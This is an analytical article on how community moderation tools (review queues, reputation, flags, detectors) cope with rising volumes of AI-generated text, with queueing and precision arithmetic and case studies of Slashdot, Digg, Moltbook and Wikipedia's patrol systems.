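# Community moderation and AI-generated text: how review queues, reputation systems and flags perform when volume rises

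## How review queues, reputation and flags work, and how a queue overflows

Community moderation means deciding what members of an online community may post and what stays visible afterward. Forums, encyclopedias, question-and-answer sites, open-source software projects and preprint servers all do some version of it. The work often falls to volunteer moderators, unpaid members who can remove content or suspend accounts. They rarely have time to read everything carefully, so most communities rely on queues of items awaiting review, reputations that members earn through past conduct, and flags that readers raise on posts they object to. All three predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Since then, communities have also had to use them to handle machine-generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly, whoever posts it.

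### The three instruments

A review queue is a list of items waiting for a person or a program to accept, reject or fix them. The arrival rate is how many items enter the queue in a given time, and the capacity is how many the reviewers can decide in that time. The backlog is the set of items that have arrived and still await a decision. Some communities review before publication, holding each item until someone approves it, so a slow queue makes good contributors wait. Others publish first and remove later. Their queue contains only items that a reader or a program has picked out, and bad posts stay up while it is slow.

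Reputation is a score or status that a system computes from a contributor's past conduct, often to grant rights. *Understanding Discourse Trust Levels* (Atwood, 2018) describes a typical system, the one built into the forum software Discourse. A new account starts at level 0, where it cannot flag anything and by default is limited to three topics, ten replies and two links per post. Those limits end once the user has opened five topics, read 30 posts and spent ten minutes reading them. To reach level 3, a member must, over the last 100 days, have visited on half the days, replied in ten topics, received 20 likes, and drawn no more than five spam or offensive flags that a moderator confirmed. The likes must also come from at least five people on at least seven days, so that two friends can't promote each other by trading them. The requirements for the lower levels mostly measure time spent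 on the site, and a program can meet them as easily as a person can.

A flag is a reader's report that an item may break a rule, and it usually sends the item to a queue. Crawford and Gillespie (2014), in *What is a flag for?*, called flags "a thin form of communication". Users of the video service Vine flagged with one click and gave no reason. YouTube offered menus, sub-menus and a text box, but none of the sites they examined let a reader mark something as troubling and still worth keeping. They thought flags helped operators by recruiting readers to search a collection too large for staff to search, and by letting operators justify a removal as the community's wish. People who flag often get little in return. *Cleaning Up the Streets* (2023), a study of people who flag social media posts, found that platforms often design flags without adequate thought for the users who rely on them.

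### One post, from submission to appeal

Suppose someone who joined a forum an hour ago posts a fluent, slightly off-topic reply that recommends a product.

Many large platforms run an automatic filter at this point. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which a program estimates how harmful each post is likely to be, removes posts above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and sends the rest to people. Lykouris and Weng object to fixing the thresholds in advance because reviewers then get more posts than they can handle on busy days, and on quiet days sit idle while the program makes mistakes they would have caught. Their rule sends a post to a person only when the expected harm of leaving it to the program outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause for other posts.

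The reply scores low and appears on the forum, where a reader flags it as spam. On Discourse, with default settings, one spam flag from a level-3 member immediately hides a level-0 member's post. Flags from other readers add up to a score, and the software hides the post when the score passes a threshold. According to Discourse's *Managing user reputation and flag priorities*, a flag's weight depends on the reader's trust level and on how often moderators agreed with that reader's last 100 flags.

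Once the reply is in the queue, a person or program has to do triage, a quick first look that decides which items get full review and in what order. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes this step at Facebook, where thousands of reviewers work through many queues. Each report creates a job, so two people who flag the same post at different times create two jobs. Software ranks the jobs by a formula that may use age, predicted audience, likely severity or a mix of these. Any formula leaves some posts waiting. When the Facebook team simulated giving extra weight to posts about civic matters, health and COVID, reviewers reached more of those posts but fewer of the widely seen posts overall.

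Eventually a moderator opens the flagged post and agrees with the flag, disagrees or ignores it. The moderator can also delete the post, silence the author (which stops them from posting) or suspend the account. The decision is added to the flagger's accuracy record and the author's conduct record. If the software has already hidden the post, the author gets a message inviting an edit. Editing makes the post visible again immediately, but it stays in the queue. After a second round of flags, the author can no longer restore the post by editing it, and a moderator has to decide.

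Contributors may be able to appeal moderation decisions they think are wrong. AskHistorians, a Reddit community where experts answer history questions, has an appeals system for people whom moderators wrongly suspect of using a language model. Appeals protect contributors, but each one adds to the review workload.

### Cheap to write, slow to check

These arrangements took shape when people had to write detailed answers themselves, and the effort involved limited how many arrived, although nobody had planned it that way. A language model can now produce twenty detailed answers in minutes at almost no cost, but a reviewer still has to read each one, look up its claims and decide what to do with it. Gilbert, who studies online communities and moderates AskHistorians, reports in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now* (2026) that the team used to spend its time judging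 expertise and now also has to judge whether a person wrote the answer.

Academic publishing, which also relies on queues and largely unpaid reviewers, has unusually good data on rising volume, some of it collected in *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026). Submissions to Elsevier's journals rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and Springer Nature's rose by more than 30 percent. In one large submission system, invitations to review more than doubled over eight years, while the share that reviewers accepted fell from 43 percent in 2018 to 22 percent in 2024. Doubling the invitations while halving the acceptance rate yields roughly the same number of reviews. Language models can't fully explain the decline, because it started long before them. At six ecology and evolution journals, the share of invitations that led to a completed review fell from about 56 to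 37 percent between 2003 and 2015.

What should happen if attention stays fixed and writing keeps getting cheaper? Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, has a small model of it. Each author has a reputation ρ, the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct paper gains the reader V, using an incorrect one costs D, and checking a paper first costs c, which rises as more papers compete for the same attention. The reader can:

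- ignore the paper, for a payoff of 0;
- trust it without checking, for ρV − (1 − ρ)D;
- check it and use it only if it is correct, for ρV − c.

Readers do better to check an author than to ignore them when the author's reputation ρ is above c/V, and better to check than to trust them when ρ is below 1 − c/D. If V = 1 and D = 2, readers check authors with reputations between 0.2 and 0.9 when c is 0.2, but only those between 0.5 and 0.75 when c is 0.5. Once c reaches two-thirds, readers check no one, and they believe every author with a reputation above two-thirds and ignore every author below it.

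So under load, reviewers use reputation as a substitute for checking rather than as a guide to what to check. Kuhle cites an experiment in which Huber and colleagues sent referees the same paper but varied which author's name appeared on it. Of the referees who saw only a Nobel laureate's name, 23 percent recommended rejection, compared with 48 percent of those who saw no name and 65 percent of those who saw only a junior co-author's name.

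AI-generated text also weakens a shortcut that reviewers used in triage, when careless work tended to look careless. Achim points to evidence that among manuscripts written with a language model's help, more sophisticated prose goes with *lower* odds of later publication, the reverse of the pattern for human-written manuscripts. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, make a similar argument about polish for app stores, code-sharing platforms and others that certify submissions. If reviewers learn less from a quick look than they used to, each item may now take more work to check.

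Software might also reduce the effort of checking. In Kuhle's model, if AI cuts the attention a check requires faster than it cuts the effort of writing, the band widens again and readers start checking newcomers they had been ignoring. How likely that is depends on what fills the queue. Bichler and Gopal separate flawed submissions, which automated tests can catch, from valid but marginal ones, which pass every such test and still take up a person's time. Curl, a data-transfer tool, has had both kinds of load, as its security inbox filled first with false reports and later with true ones. Automated tests also need something more than text to check. Bichler and Gopal mention a journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts and almost as many corrected ones (10 of 16).

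### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a forum's volunteers spend a combined 12 hours a day reviewing items, and each item takes 3 minutes, so they can review 240 items a day. They can keep up with 200 new items a day, but at 400 the backlog grows by 160 a day and reaches 4,800 after 30 days. Clearing it would then take 20 days, even if nothing new arrived.

The volunteers could avoid the backlog by hurrying. Spread over 400 items, 720 minutes allows 1.8 minutes each. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the constraint as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each one needs at the required depth, and C is the time available. When the work exceeds the time available, either some items go unreviewed or all of them get less scrutiny. Naito cites evidence from patent offices on the effects of less scrutiny. After promotions that cut the hours examiners had for each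 application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less valid on average. The example shows why a short backlog is weak evidence that a queue is working well, though reviewing forum posts differs from examining patents.

Delay becomes a problem well before arrivals reach capacity. In the simplest queueing model, the mean time an item spends in the system, waiting plus review, is

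mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals).

For the invented forum, that gives:

| Arrivals per day | Share of capacity | Mean time in system | Mean number of items in system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 36 minutes | 5 |
| 230 | 96% | 2.4 hours | 23 |
| 239 | 99.6% | 24 hours | 239 |

Raising arrivals from 200 to 230 items a day is a 15 percent increase, but it quadruples the delay. Adding another nine items a day then multiplies the delay by ten. This happens because posts come in bunches, and reviewers can only clear a bunch with their spare capacity, which is 40 items a day in the top row and one in the bottom row. They can't save unused capacity from quiet periods for when a bunch arrives.

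The formula makes strong assumptions. Items arrive randomly and independently at a constant average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. A single reviewer, or a team that behaves like one, works through one queue at a steady average pace around the clock. No item leaves before its turn, and the system has run long enough to settle. For the forum, this means the 12 reviewer-hours are spread evenly over day and night. If all the volunteers sleep at the same time, real delays will be longer. The formula also holds only while the arrival rate stays below capacity. Above capacity, the wait keeps growing and has no stable average.

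Makhijani and colleagues found these assumptions too far from reality at Facebook, where arrival rates shift and reviewers may have more work than they can handle, so they built a simulator. In it, delay also rises sharply as reviewers approach full utilisation (the share of their available time that jobs take up). Moving one simulated queue to reviewers in Texas raised utilisation from 96.4 to 99.6 percent and the mean time from report to decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) defends steady rates as a fair approximation for large platforms, because posts pass through moderation quickly compared with the months or years of data behind the estimates. It acknowledges that the approximation fails when a coordinated flood of bad posts arrives, which is a concern for small communities when text is easy to generate.

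Adding reviewers helps for a while. If the forum's 200 daily items grow by 30 percent a year, they pass 240 in about eight months. At that growth rate, doubling capacity delays overflow by another 2.6 years according to Naito's formula, which uses assumed rather than measured growth rates. Slowing growth delays overflow longer than adding capacity does, which is the reason for a rate limit, a cap on how many items one contributor may submit or keep open in a period. Such a cap does little if the number of contributors, or of accounts per contributor, grows instead.

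Overload can also make itself worse. Achim describes a model by Bergstrom and Gross in which extra submissions strain reviewers, strained reviewers make more mistakes, and the mistakes encourage people to submit more. In Achim's own model, reviewers also give less time as the expected value of what they review falls.

### The arithmetic of a detector

A program that detects machine-generated text could reduce reviewers' work, but it may also mark many legitimate posts. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of machine-generated posts and wrongly marks 5 percent of human ones. These wrong marks are false positives, legitimate items that the system treats as violations. If 5 percent of 1,000 posts, or 50, are machine-generated, the detector catches 45 of them and also marks 47 or 48 of the 950 human posts. Its precision, the share of marked items that are violations, is therefore 45 out of about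 92, or 49 percent.

If half the posts are machine-generated, the same detector marks 450 of those and 25 human posts, and its precision is 95 percent. In general, with a share p of machine-generated posts,

precision = 0.9p / (0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)).

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works through a similar example with a slightly better detector. The same detector has 16 percent precision when 1 percent of essays are machine-generated and 95 percent when half are.

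So a moderator needs to know the base rate, which varies a lot between sites. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had generated or edited. The figure was 11.6 percent on the best-connected sites and 27.5 percent on the least connected. Gilbert gives about 5 percent for Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40 percent for LinkedIn. A community can't measure its own rate just by counting the posts a detector marks. In the first example above, the detector marks about 9 percent of posts when the true rate is 5 percent. Visokay and colleagues correct for this partly by running their detectors on pages from before 2022, when nearly every positive had to be false.

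The 5 percent error rate is an illustration, and good detectors can do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false-positive rates for two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed. The rates rose when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use. With a false-positive rate of 0.5 percent, precision in the forum where 5 percent of posts are AI-generated would be about 90 percent. But an error rate measured on one group of writers may not hold for another. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), several detectors had false-positive rates ranging from 0.2 to 100 percent on academic writing from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English speakers. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one widely downloaded detector marked 81.4 percent of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated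 and tended to rate human text as *more* machine-like than machine text.

At 49 percent precision, a moderator who suspends every author the detector marks is wrong about half the time. Waiting for a second or third mark helps less than it seems to. If errors were random, a member who wrote 50 posts without AI would have a 92 percent chance of at least one false mark at the 5 percent rate. In practice errors follow writing style, so false marks will fall repeatedly on some members, and repeated marks on one person are not independent evidence. Gilbert says that people falsely accused on AskHistorians are often English learners or people with disabilities, and that some of them leave.

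A detector can still help with triage. Suppose readers' flags have already narrowed the pool to posts of which a third are machine-generated. On that pool, the same detector, which catches 90 percent of machine-generated posts and wrongly flags 5 percent of human ones, has a precision of 90 percent. That figure is optimistic, since the human posts that strike readers as robotic may well be the ones that fool the detector. A dispute arose at Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over whether moderators could act on such evidence at all.

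### Where such a system can fail

Communities combine the three instruments very differently, but the same questions can be put to each of them.

- What holds the arrival rate down? It might be a rate limit, or an admission threshold (a minimum record a person must have before the system accepts a contribution from them), or only the effort of writing.
- Who or what decides the order in which reviewers see items, and which items wait longest as a result?
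- Can reviewers tell a good item from a bad one in the time they have, and what happens to a contributor when they get it wrong?
- How long will reviewers keep going, particularly unpaid ones, if more and more of what they read is worthless?
- What does a contributor stand to gain from submitting one more item, and what does it cost them if the item turns out to be junk?

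## Slashdot and Digg: moderation by readers' votes

A community can do without a review queue if readers sort the posts themselves by voting them up or down. Slashdot and Digg, two technology news sites, both relied on this but had very different rules about who could vote. Slashdot lets a changing group of established readers cast a few votes each, and other readers check those votes. Digg, which reopened to the public in January 2026, let anyone with a free account vote. It closed two months later, and its chief executive said the company could no longer trust the votes.

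### How Slashdot hands out votes

Slashdot's paid editors choose about two dozen stories a day, and readers comment on each one. In 2003 the median story drew 257 comments. The site allows anonymous comments and doesn't delete what people post, so moderation decides what most readers see. In *Slashdot Moderation* (1999), the site's founder Rob Malda, who posts as CmdrTaco, describes how the job passed from a few hand-picked people to 400 moderators and then to most regular users.

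*Slash(dot) and Burn* (Lampe and Resnick, 2004) describes the system as it stood in 2003. Each comment had a score between −1 and +5. A registered user's comment normally started at +1 and an anonymous one at 0. Users with especially high karma, Slashdot's name for reputation, started at +2, and those with especially low karma at 0 or −1. Readers could set the lowest score they wanted to see. By default, a comment that started a thread appeared at +1 or above, but a reply appeared only at +4 or above. A reply that started at +1 therefore needed three upvotes before readers on the default settings would see it without clicking.

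Slashdot members with high karma become eligible to moderate, and the software occasionally gives one of them five points to use within three days. Each point moves one comment up or down by one, and the moderator picks a reason from a list that includes "Insightful", "Funny", "Offtopic" and "Troll". In its guide, *Moderation and Metamoderation*, Slashdot compares the job to jury duty, because nobody knows when they will be selected, and asks moderators to promote more than they demote. Points expire so that members can't stockpile them. The software issues points in proportion to the number of comments, and keeps them scarce enough that not every comment can reach +5.

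Other readers then check the moderators' votes, a process Slashdot calls metamoderation. A metamoderator gets a batch of past votes, sees the comment and the moderator's reason for each, and marks the vote fair or unfair. According to a copy of the instructions posted in the mailing-list thread *Smalltalk & Squeak featured on Slashdot*, each batch held ten votes picked at random from the previous few weeks, and poorly ranked moderators would lose their eligibility. The random draw makes collusion harder, because friends who vote for each other's comments can't also arrange to judge each other's votes.

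### Two months of Slashdot's logs

Lampe and Resnick analysed Slashdot's logs from 31 May to 30 July 2003. Users posted 489,948 comments in that time, and moderators cast 293,608 votes, or about 0.6 per comment. Metamoderators made 1,576,937 judgements, more than five for every vote. Voting was spread across 24,069 moderators, who cast a median of seven votes each. Paid staff cast only 2.4 percent of the votes, although they had unlimited points. Even so, 72 percent of comments received no votes, and almost half of the rest received only one.

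The moderators mostly agreed with each other. Metamoderators called 92 percent of the votes they judged fair, including 94 percent of upvotes and 77 percent of downvotes. They disagreed with most of the votes they judged for only 453 moderators, about 2 percent. These figures may overstate the agreement somewhat, because metamoderators saw the moderator's decision before giving their own. Nobody independently scored a sample of comments, which Lampe and Resnick suggest as a further test.

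Speed was a bigger problem. Half of a typical story's comments arrived within 174 minutes. Comments that reached +4 took a median of 148 minutes to get there, and more than 40 percent of them took longer than 174. Many of the best comments therefore became prominent only after the conversation was half over. Bad comments sank faster, taking a median of 28 minutes to fall to 0 or below. That makes sense, since an ordinary comment is one vote away from 0 and three away from +4.

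Which comments got a vote depended heavily on where they stood in the thread:

| Position of comment | Share that received a vote | Median time to first vote | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth of the thread | 59% | 22 minutes | 1.77 |
| Middle of the thread | 25% | 79 minutes | 1.46 |
| Last fifth of the thread | 7% | 288 minutes | 1.24 |
| Opens a new line of discussion | 48% | 46 minutes | 1.73 |
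| Replies to another comment | 22% | 120 minutes | 1.40 |

Starting scores also affected which comments moderators voted on. Moderators voted on 30 percent of comments that started at +2 but only 9 percent of those that started at −1.

The gaps for late comments, replies and comments by people with low karma remained when Lampe and Resnick controlled for the author's karma, anonymity and the length of the comment. Those are crude measures of quality, so these comments may still just be worse. Downvotes that metamoderators judged unfair offer a better test, because all of the affected comments deserved higher scores. Another moderator had corrected the downvote 57 percent of the time if the comment's score was 4, but only 25 percent of the time if it was −1. The most likely explanation is that moderators weren't looking at the low-scoring comments. Overall, moderators reversed 40 percent of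 unfair downvotes and 34 percent of unfair upvotes.

Lampe and Resnick's claim about starting scores is also doubtful. They write that comments with higher starting scores got their first vote sooner, but their table shows the reverse, with a median of 37 minutes for comments that started at −1 and 108 minutes for those that started at +2.

Moderators missed these comments because they read the site as other readers did, from the top and often with low-scoring comments hidden. This made moderating easy, which helps to keep volunteers, but it left to chance which comments got reviewed. Lampe and Resnick proposed a view for moderators that would highlight any comment too few of them had seen. If enough moderators saw a comment and left its score alone, the software would treat the score as correct and stop highlighting the comment. They expected this to require only a little more effort from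 moderators. Giving early votes more weight would also speed up moderation, but one hasty moderator could then do more damage.

A program could also exploit the advantage of commenting early, since it can reply to every story within seconds. People already exploited it by hand. In TurnKey Linux's *An experiment*, a blogger describes writing seven comments that followed a set of rules for pleasing Slashdot's moderators. Six reached +5, and the blogger's karma went from neutral to excellent in 48 hours, so later comments would start at +2. Seven comments by one person prove little, but the blogger credited a snowball effect for first posts, which fits the logs. Rationing votes does not prevent this, because the moderators' votes are genuine.

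### Digg's two months

Kevin Rose founded Digg in 2004 as a site where readers voted on links. It became very popular, then declined and changed owners several times. In 2025 Rose and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, announced that they had bought it back, and after a closed trial they opened a public beta on 14 January 2026. According to Popular Science's *Digg is back to take on Reddit*, anyone with a free account could submit posts and vote on them.

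Digg had expected bots. 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return* describes the company's plan to combine several ways of verifying people, and perhaps to require proof that members owned a product before joining a community about it.

As soon as Digg's beta opened, spammers noticed that links from the site could still help a page rise in Google's search results, chief executive Justin Mezzell wrote in a letter, *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used both its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that "none of it was enough". On 13 March the company closed the site and laid off much of its staff. A user writing on the blog Set Side B complained that everyone's posts, comments and votes had vanished without warning.

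As another reason, Mezzell said Digg had underestimated how attached people were to their existing communities and how hard it would be to get them to move and bring others along. In a post on X quoted by the Daily Dot, the company explained the layoffs without blaming bots: "We just haven't found the right product-market fit yet." Reuters reported that Digg was shrinking after failing to find a market against established platforms.

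Digg returned in May 2026 as an aggregator of social media posts, starting with those about AI, so it no longer depends on its own community to supply links. Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news* describes an early version at a new address, which Rose said would move back to digg.com when it was ready.

### How much the bots explain

Digg's letter is good evidence that its managers lost confidence in the votes, but much weaker evidence of how many votes were fake. The company did not publish its total number of accounts, so readers can't tell whether tens of thousands of bans removed most accounts or very few. It also did not estimate how many votes came from bots or how many people it banned by mistake, and it gave no example of a post that fake votes had pushed to the top.

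Mezzell's claim that the accounts were "sophisticated AI agents" is also unsupported. A simple script can open accounts and vote without a language model. In the Slashdot thread under sdinfoserv's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), one commenter objected that AI spam is usually painfully obvious. That may be true of comments, but votes contain no text to recognise.

Mezzell also wrote that this was a problem for the whole internet, and some outside evidence supports that. Fortune (2026) reported in July that bots already accounted for more than half of web traffic, which the head of the network company Cloudflare had not expected until the end of 2027. But about two-thirds of the AI-driven traffic came from crawlers gathering training data, which don't open accounts or vote.

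Bots and weak demand are hard to separate as causes of Digg's failure, because each makes the other worse. Suppose a spammer can cast 25 fake votes for a link. If 50 real people vote on a typical post, the fake votes are a third of the total. If 5,000 people do, they are about half a percent. A site with few real voters is therefore easier to manipulate, and people have less reason to join a site whose rankings look manipulated. Digg might have coped with the same bots if it had had Reddit's audience, or it might have failed even without bots.

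### A forum with 88 accounts per person

Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened in late January 2026 for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), agents there can post, comment, vote and earn karma, and by February the homepage showed a count of more than 2.8 million agents.

The security company Wiz got into Moltbook's database through an exposed key and reported in *Hacking Moltbook* that 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million agents at the time, or about 88 each. Anyone could register millions of agents because the site had no rate limit on registration, and people could post while posing as agents. The key also let outsiders write to every table in the database, so they could have altered the site's records without using an account.

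Votes on Moltbook did little to sort posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 53.9 percent of posts and 97.3 percent of 6.7 million comments received no upvotes. Most Slashdot comments got no votes either, but Slashdot deliberately kept votes scarce, and its moderators used about a fifth of them to demote comments. Moltbook posts received roughly one downvote for every 160 upvotes. Agents tended to respond to a comment by writing another, which added volume without helping anyone decide what to read.

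*Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) is more positive about the site's reputation system. It found a correlation of 0.43 between an agent's karma and its number of followers, and took this as a sign that agents trust those with a good record. That seems too generous, because karma accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in followers, and an agent that gets a lot of attention will tend to collect both. If one person owns dozens of agents, the karma and followers may not come from independent sources.

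*When Agents Talk* (2026) documents people getting around Moltbook's verification to run high-volume spam campaigns. It also notes that owners write the files that set their agents' beliefs and posting habits. A thousand agents with the same instructions are closer to one voter than to a thousand. Still, there is much better evidence that Moltbook accounts weren't scarce than that anyone rigged votes, and the most visible failure was that agents hardly voted.

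### What rationing votes can and can't do

Digg tried to find and remove fake accounts, but anyone who lost a free account could open another. Slashdot instead limits what an account can do before anyone knows whether it is fake.

Suppose someone controls 200 of a site's 20,000 accounts. If every account can vote on everything, all 200 can vote for the same post, which will probably put it near the top unless the site weights votes, as X's Community Notes does by looking for agreement between people who usually disagree. Now suppose the site rations votes, so that 5 percent of accounts hold five points each at any one time. The owner first has to earn good karma for all 200 accounts, and even then only about ten of them will have points, for a total of 50.

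Rationing limits how many comments an attacker can promote, but lifting a comment from +1 to +5, the top of Slashdot's scale, takes only four points, so someone with fifty points could still promote a dozen. Metamoderation helps because in 2003 there were about five judgements for every vote, and an account that kept voting for obvious spam would soon lose its eligibility to moderate. It works less well if the promoted comment is fluent and on topic, since a vote for it will look fair. It also depends on most of the metamoderators being real users.

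Nobody has tested any of this against a flood like the one Digg described. Lampe and Resnick's logs are from 2003, and the two sites differed in more than their voting rules. Slashdot's staff chose the stories and readers voted only on the comments, while Digg's members voted on the links themselves, which were what the spammers cared about. Slashdot also picked its moderators from readers whose records it had built up over years. Digg could hardly have copied that system in January 2026, because a new site has no such records.

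Slashdot now seems to restrict new accounts as well as ration votes. In the thread about Digg's closure, one commenter wrote that Slashdot had stopped accepting new users, but another said that applicants had to explain what they would contribute. The first had originally thought the policy was stupid and would kill the site, but had started to wonder whether there was any other choice.

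## Wikipedia's edit patrol: a bot outage and review before publication

Wikipedia lets almost anyone change most of its pages, even without an account. Moderation is largely done by volunteers who revert bad edits, which means restoring an earlier version of the page. The site publishes each page's full history, so researchers can measure how long a bad edit lasted and see who removed it. They have used these records to study what happened when an anti-vandalism program stopped working and when whole language editions began holding newcomers' edits for approval.

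### What an edit passes through

Edit filters come first, comparing each edit with fixed criteria, such as whether it contains swear words or only capital letters. *Protection from Evil and Good* (2023) explains that a filter can warn the author, mark the edit for others to see or refuse it, depending on its settings. Administrators can also protect a page, which limits who may edit it. In December 2013, protected pages made up only about 0.67 percent of articles on the English Wikipedia but received about 14.3 percent of all article views.

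An edit that gets past the filters normally goes live at once. On the English edition, a bot called ClueBot NG then scores it, usually in under a second. According to Wikipedia's *User:ClueBot NG*, the bot works out how common the added words and two-word phrases are in known vandalism and in constructive edits. It feeds the results and other statistics about the edit into a neural network trained on edits that volunteers have labelled. The network gives the edit a score between 0 and 1, and the bot reverts it if the score is above a threshold.

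The bot's operators set that threshold by deciding what share of good edits they are willing to let it revert by mistake. In 2024 the limit was 0.1 percent, at which the bot catches about 40 percent of vandalism. At an earlier limit of 0.25 percent, it caught about 55 percent. If 5,000 of 100,000 edits were vandalism, the earlier limit would remove 2,750 of them and about 240 good edits, while the 2024 limit would remove 2,000 and about 95 good edits. The lower limit therefore spares about 140 good edits but leaves another 750 bad ones for people to find.

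Further rules reduce the bot's mistakes. It leaves alone whitelisted users and those with many edits and few warnings. It also normally reverts the same person on the same page only once a day, so an author whose good edit was removed can make it again, as can a persistent vandal.

People review the edits that the bot leaves in place. Some follow Recent Changes, a running list of the latest edits, while others keep a watchlist of articles they care about. Patrollers can also use Huggle or STiki, tools that *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016) describes as producing a filtered live queue. Huggle puts the edits most likely to be vandalism at the top. Its ranking has drawn on ORES, a service that estimates how likely an edit is to be damaging. In *ORES* (2019), Halfaker and Geiger explain that they kept the service's code and training data open so that volunteers could question its scores and use them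 to build their own tools.

*Study of vandalism survival times* (Cobb, 2009) found that the median time to correct vandalism on the English Wikipedia had fallen to four minutes.

### The two queues for new articles

A new article takes longer to judge than a changed sentence, and the English Wikipedia has two queues for reviewing new articles. An editor with an established account can publish an article immediately. Wikipedia's new pages patrol then checks it, unless the author has a permission that exempts their articles. Visitors can read the article in the meantime, but search engines aren't supposed to index it until a patroller has approved it. However, according to the patrol's guide, some of the oldest unreviewed pages may already be indexed.

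Patrollers look first for attacks on people, copyright violations and vandalism, and act on these at once. For most other problems, the guide asks them to wait at least an hour before proposing deletion, to avoid driving away an author who is still writing. Patrollers read the article, at least spot-check its sources and consider whether the subject is notable (roughly, whether independent sources have covered it in enough depth). They can then mark the page as reviewed, start a week-long deletion discussion or move the page to a separate area for drafts. They may not move an article to drafts twice, or over someone's objection.

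Patrollers disagree about how much attention to give notability. Judging it can require a long search and some knowledge of the subject, and some patrollers argue that too much attention to it causes backlogs. Under the guide, a patroller who is unsure can leave an article for someone else. That is sensible for any one article, but it probably means the hardest ones wait longest. In May 2024 the patrol had 809 reviewers, or 1,668 counting administrators, who can also do the work.

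In Articles for Creation, the other queue, reviewers check drafts before publication. People with very new accounts can't publish an article directly, so they submit a draft, which a reviewer accepts or declines. The author can revise a declined draft and resubmit it, so one weak draft may need several reviews.

### Four outages in 2011

ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) used the outages as a natural experiment to compare the patrol's work with and without the bot. During the outages, the overall time to revert bad edits almost doubled. Editors at first reverted a significantly smaller share of the edits made in those periods, but they caught up later. In a post about the paper, Geiger (2013) concluded that people had taken over the bot's work but done it far more slowly.

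So the bot mainly got vandalism removed sooner, which matters on a busy page. At 1,000 views an hour, about three people see vandalism that lasts ten seconds, while about 130 see vandalism that lasts eight minutes.

The result also suggests that the patrol had some spare capacity, since otherwise the backlog would have kept growing until the bot came back. But the volunteers may have taken the time from writing articles or checking less obvious edits, which reversion times don't measure. A few weeks of extra effort don't show that people would have kept it up for a year. A study of reverts also misses any damage that nobody noticed.

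### Holding edits for approval

A wiki can keep vandalism from appearing instead of removing it faster. Several language editions do this with FlaggedRevs, software that publishes trusted editors' edits immediately but queues edits by people with new accounts or none. Readers see the last approved version until a reviewer has checked the queued edit. On the German edition, an account automatically becomes trusted after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with comments.

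In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied 17 of the 24 editions that had turned the software on, leaving out those with too few edits or incomplete records. They took monthly figures for the year before and the year after each edition switched, and tested whether the level or the trend changed at that point. Because the editions vary widely in size, they expressed each edition's figures in its own standard deviations. A figure that dropped once, at the switch, and was otherwise constant would show a fall of about 2 standard deviations.

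| Who made the edits | Reverted edits that readers could see | Share of edits reverted | Number of edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without accounts | −1.78* | −0.08 | −0.63* |
| New accounts, first edit | −1.76* | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Returning registered editors | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| Everyone | −1.27* | −0.33 | −0.32 |

*Immediate change in standard deviations. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.*

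The first column shows a very large fall in visible damage from the groups whose edits had to wait. This is almost automatic, because rejected edits never reach readers. The study found no good evidence for the more interesting hope that people would take more care if they knew somebody would check their work. Reviewers rejected about the same share of edits as before.

Holding edits had only a small effect on whether newcomers came back. Tran and colleagues looked at nearly two million newcomers and counted those who returned for a second editing session within 60 days. Among registered newcomers whose first edit never appeared, the return rate was about 67 percent before the change and fell by about 2 percent afterward. But a single return doesn't show whether someone became a regular editor.

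The evidence on total contributions is less reassuring than Tran and colleagues suggest. They write that the fall in edits by people without accounts is no longer statistically significant once they correct for running many tests. But the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so the fall is still significant. For all editors together, they estimate an immediate drop of 0.32 standard deviations and a further drop of 0.064 each month relative to the earlier trend. Neither estimate is statistically significant, but together they would amount to about one standard deviation after a year, so the study does not rule out a fall in total edits.

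The average also combines 17 editions with very different waits. When Tran and colleagues wrote, the German edition had 19,994 people with review rights, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. The Russian edition had 2,422 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days. Authors may well react differently to a wait of two weeks than to one of a few hours. FlaggedRevs also didn't notify authors when reviewers approved or rejected their edits.

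Review before publication also gives reviewers more to do, because somebody has to approve the good edits too. If untrusted editors make 1,000 edits a day and 200 are bad, patrollers checking published edits must find and revert those 200, while reviewers holding edits for approval must decide on all 1,000. Turning the system on also created an immediate backlog, because it applied to past edits by untrusted editors. In April 2017 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, stopped new editions from adopting FlaggedRevs, citing technical problems and the staff time needed to set it up and maintain it.

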